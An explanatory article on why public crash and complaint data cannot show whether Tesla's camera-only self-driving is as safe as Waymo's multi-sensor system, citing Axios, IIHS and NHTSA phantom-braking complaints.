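Tesla's self-driving system relies on cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, a Waymo vice president says visibility was far better with all three than when engineers removed one or more. He works for a Tesla competitor, and better visibility in Waymo's tests does not show how often a camera-only car would crash.

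Companies must report robotaxi crashes but not the miles driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* explains that Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not enough data on Tesla's robotaxi service to draw any conclusions.

Tesla's driver-assistance software has been used in private cars for much longer, but it requires a human driver to supervise it. A crash rate for those cars measures the driver and the software together. The driver may prevent a crash that the software would have caused, or stop paying attention because the software usually works. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and may do so mostly on easy roads. Comparing this rate with the rate for Waymo's driverless cars on city streets would mean comparing different tasks as well as different sensors.

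Complaints are another public source. In May 2022, NHTSA told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking. They show the problem exists, but we can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how many drivers experienced phantom braking but didn't report it.
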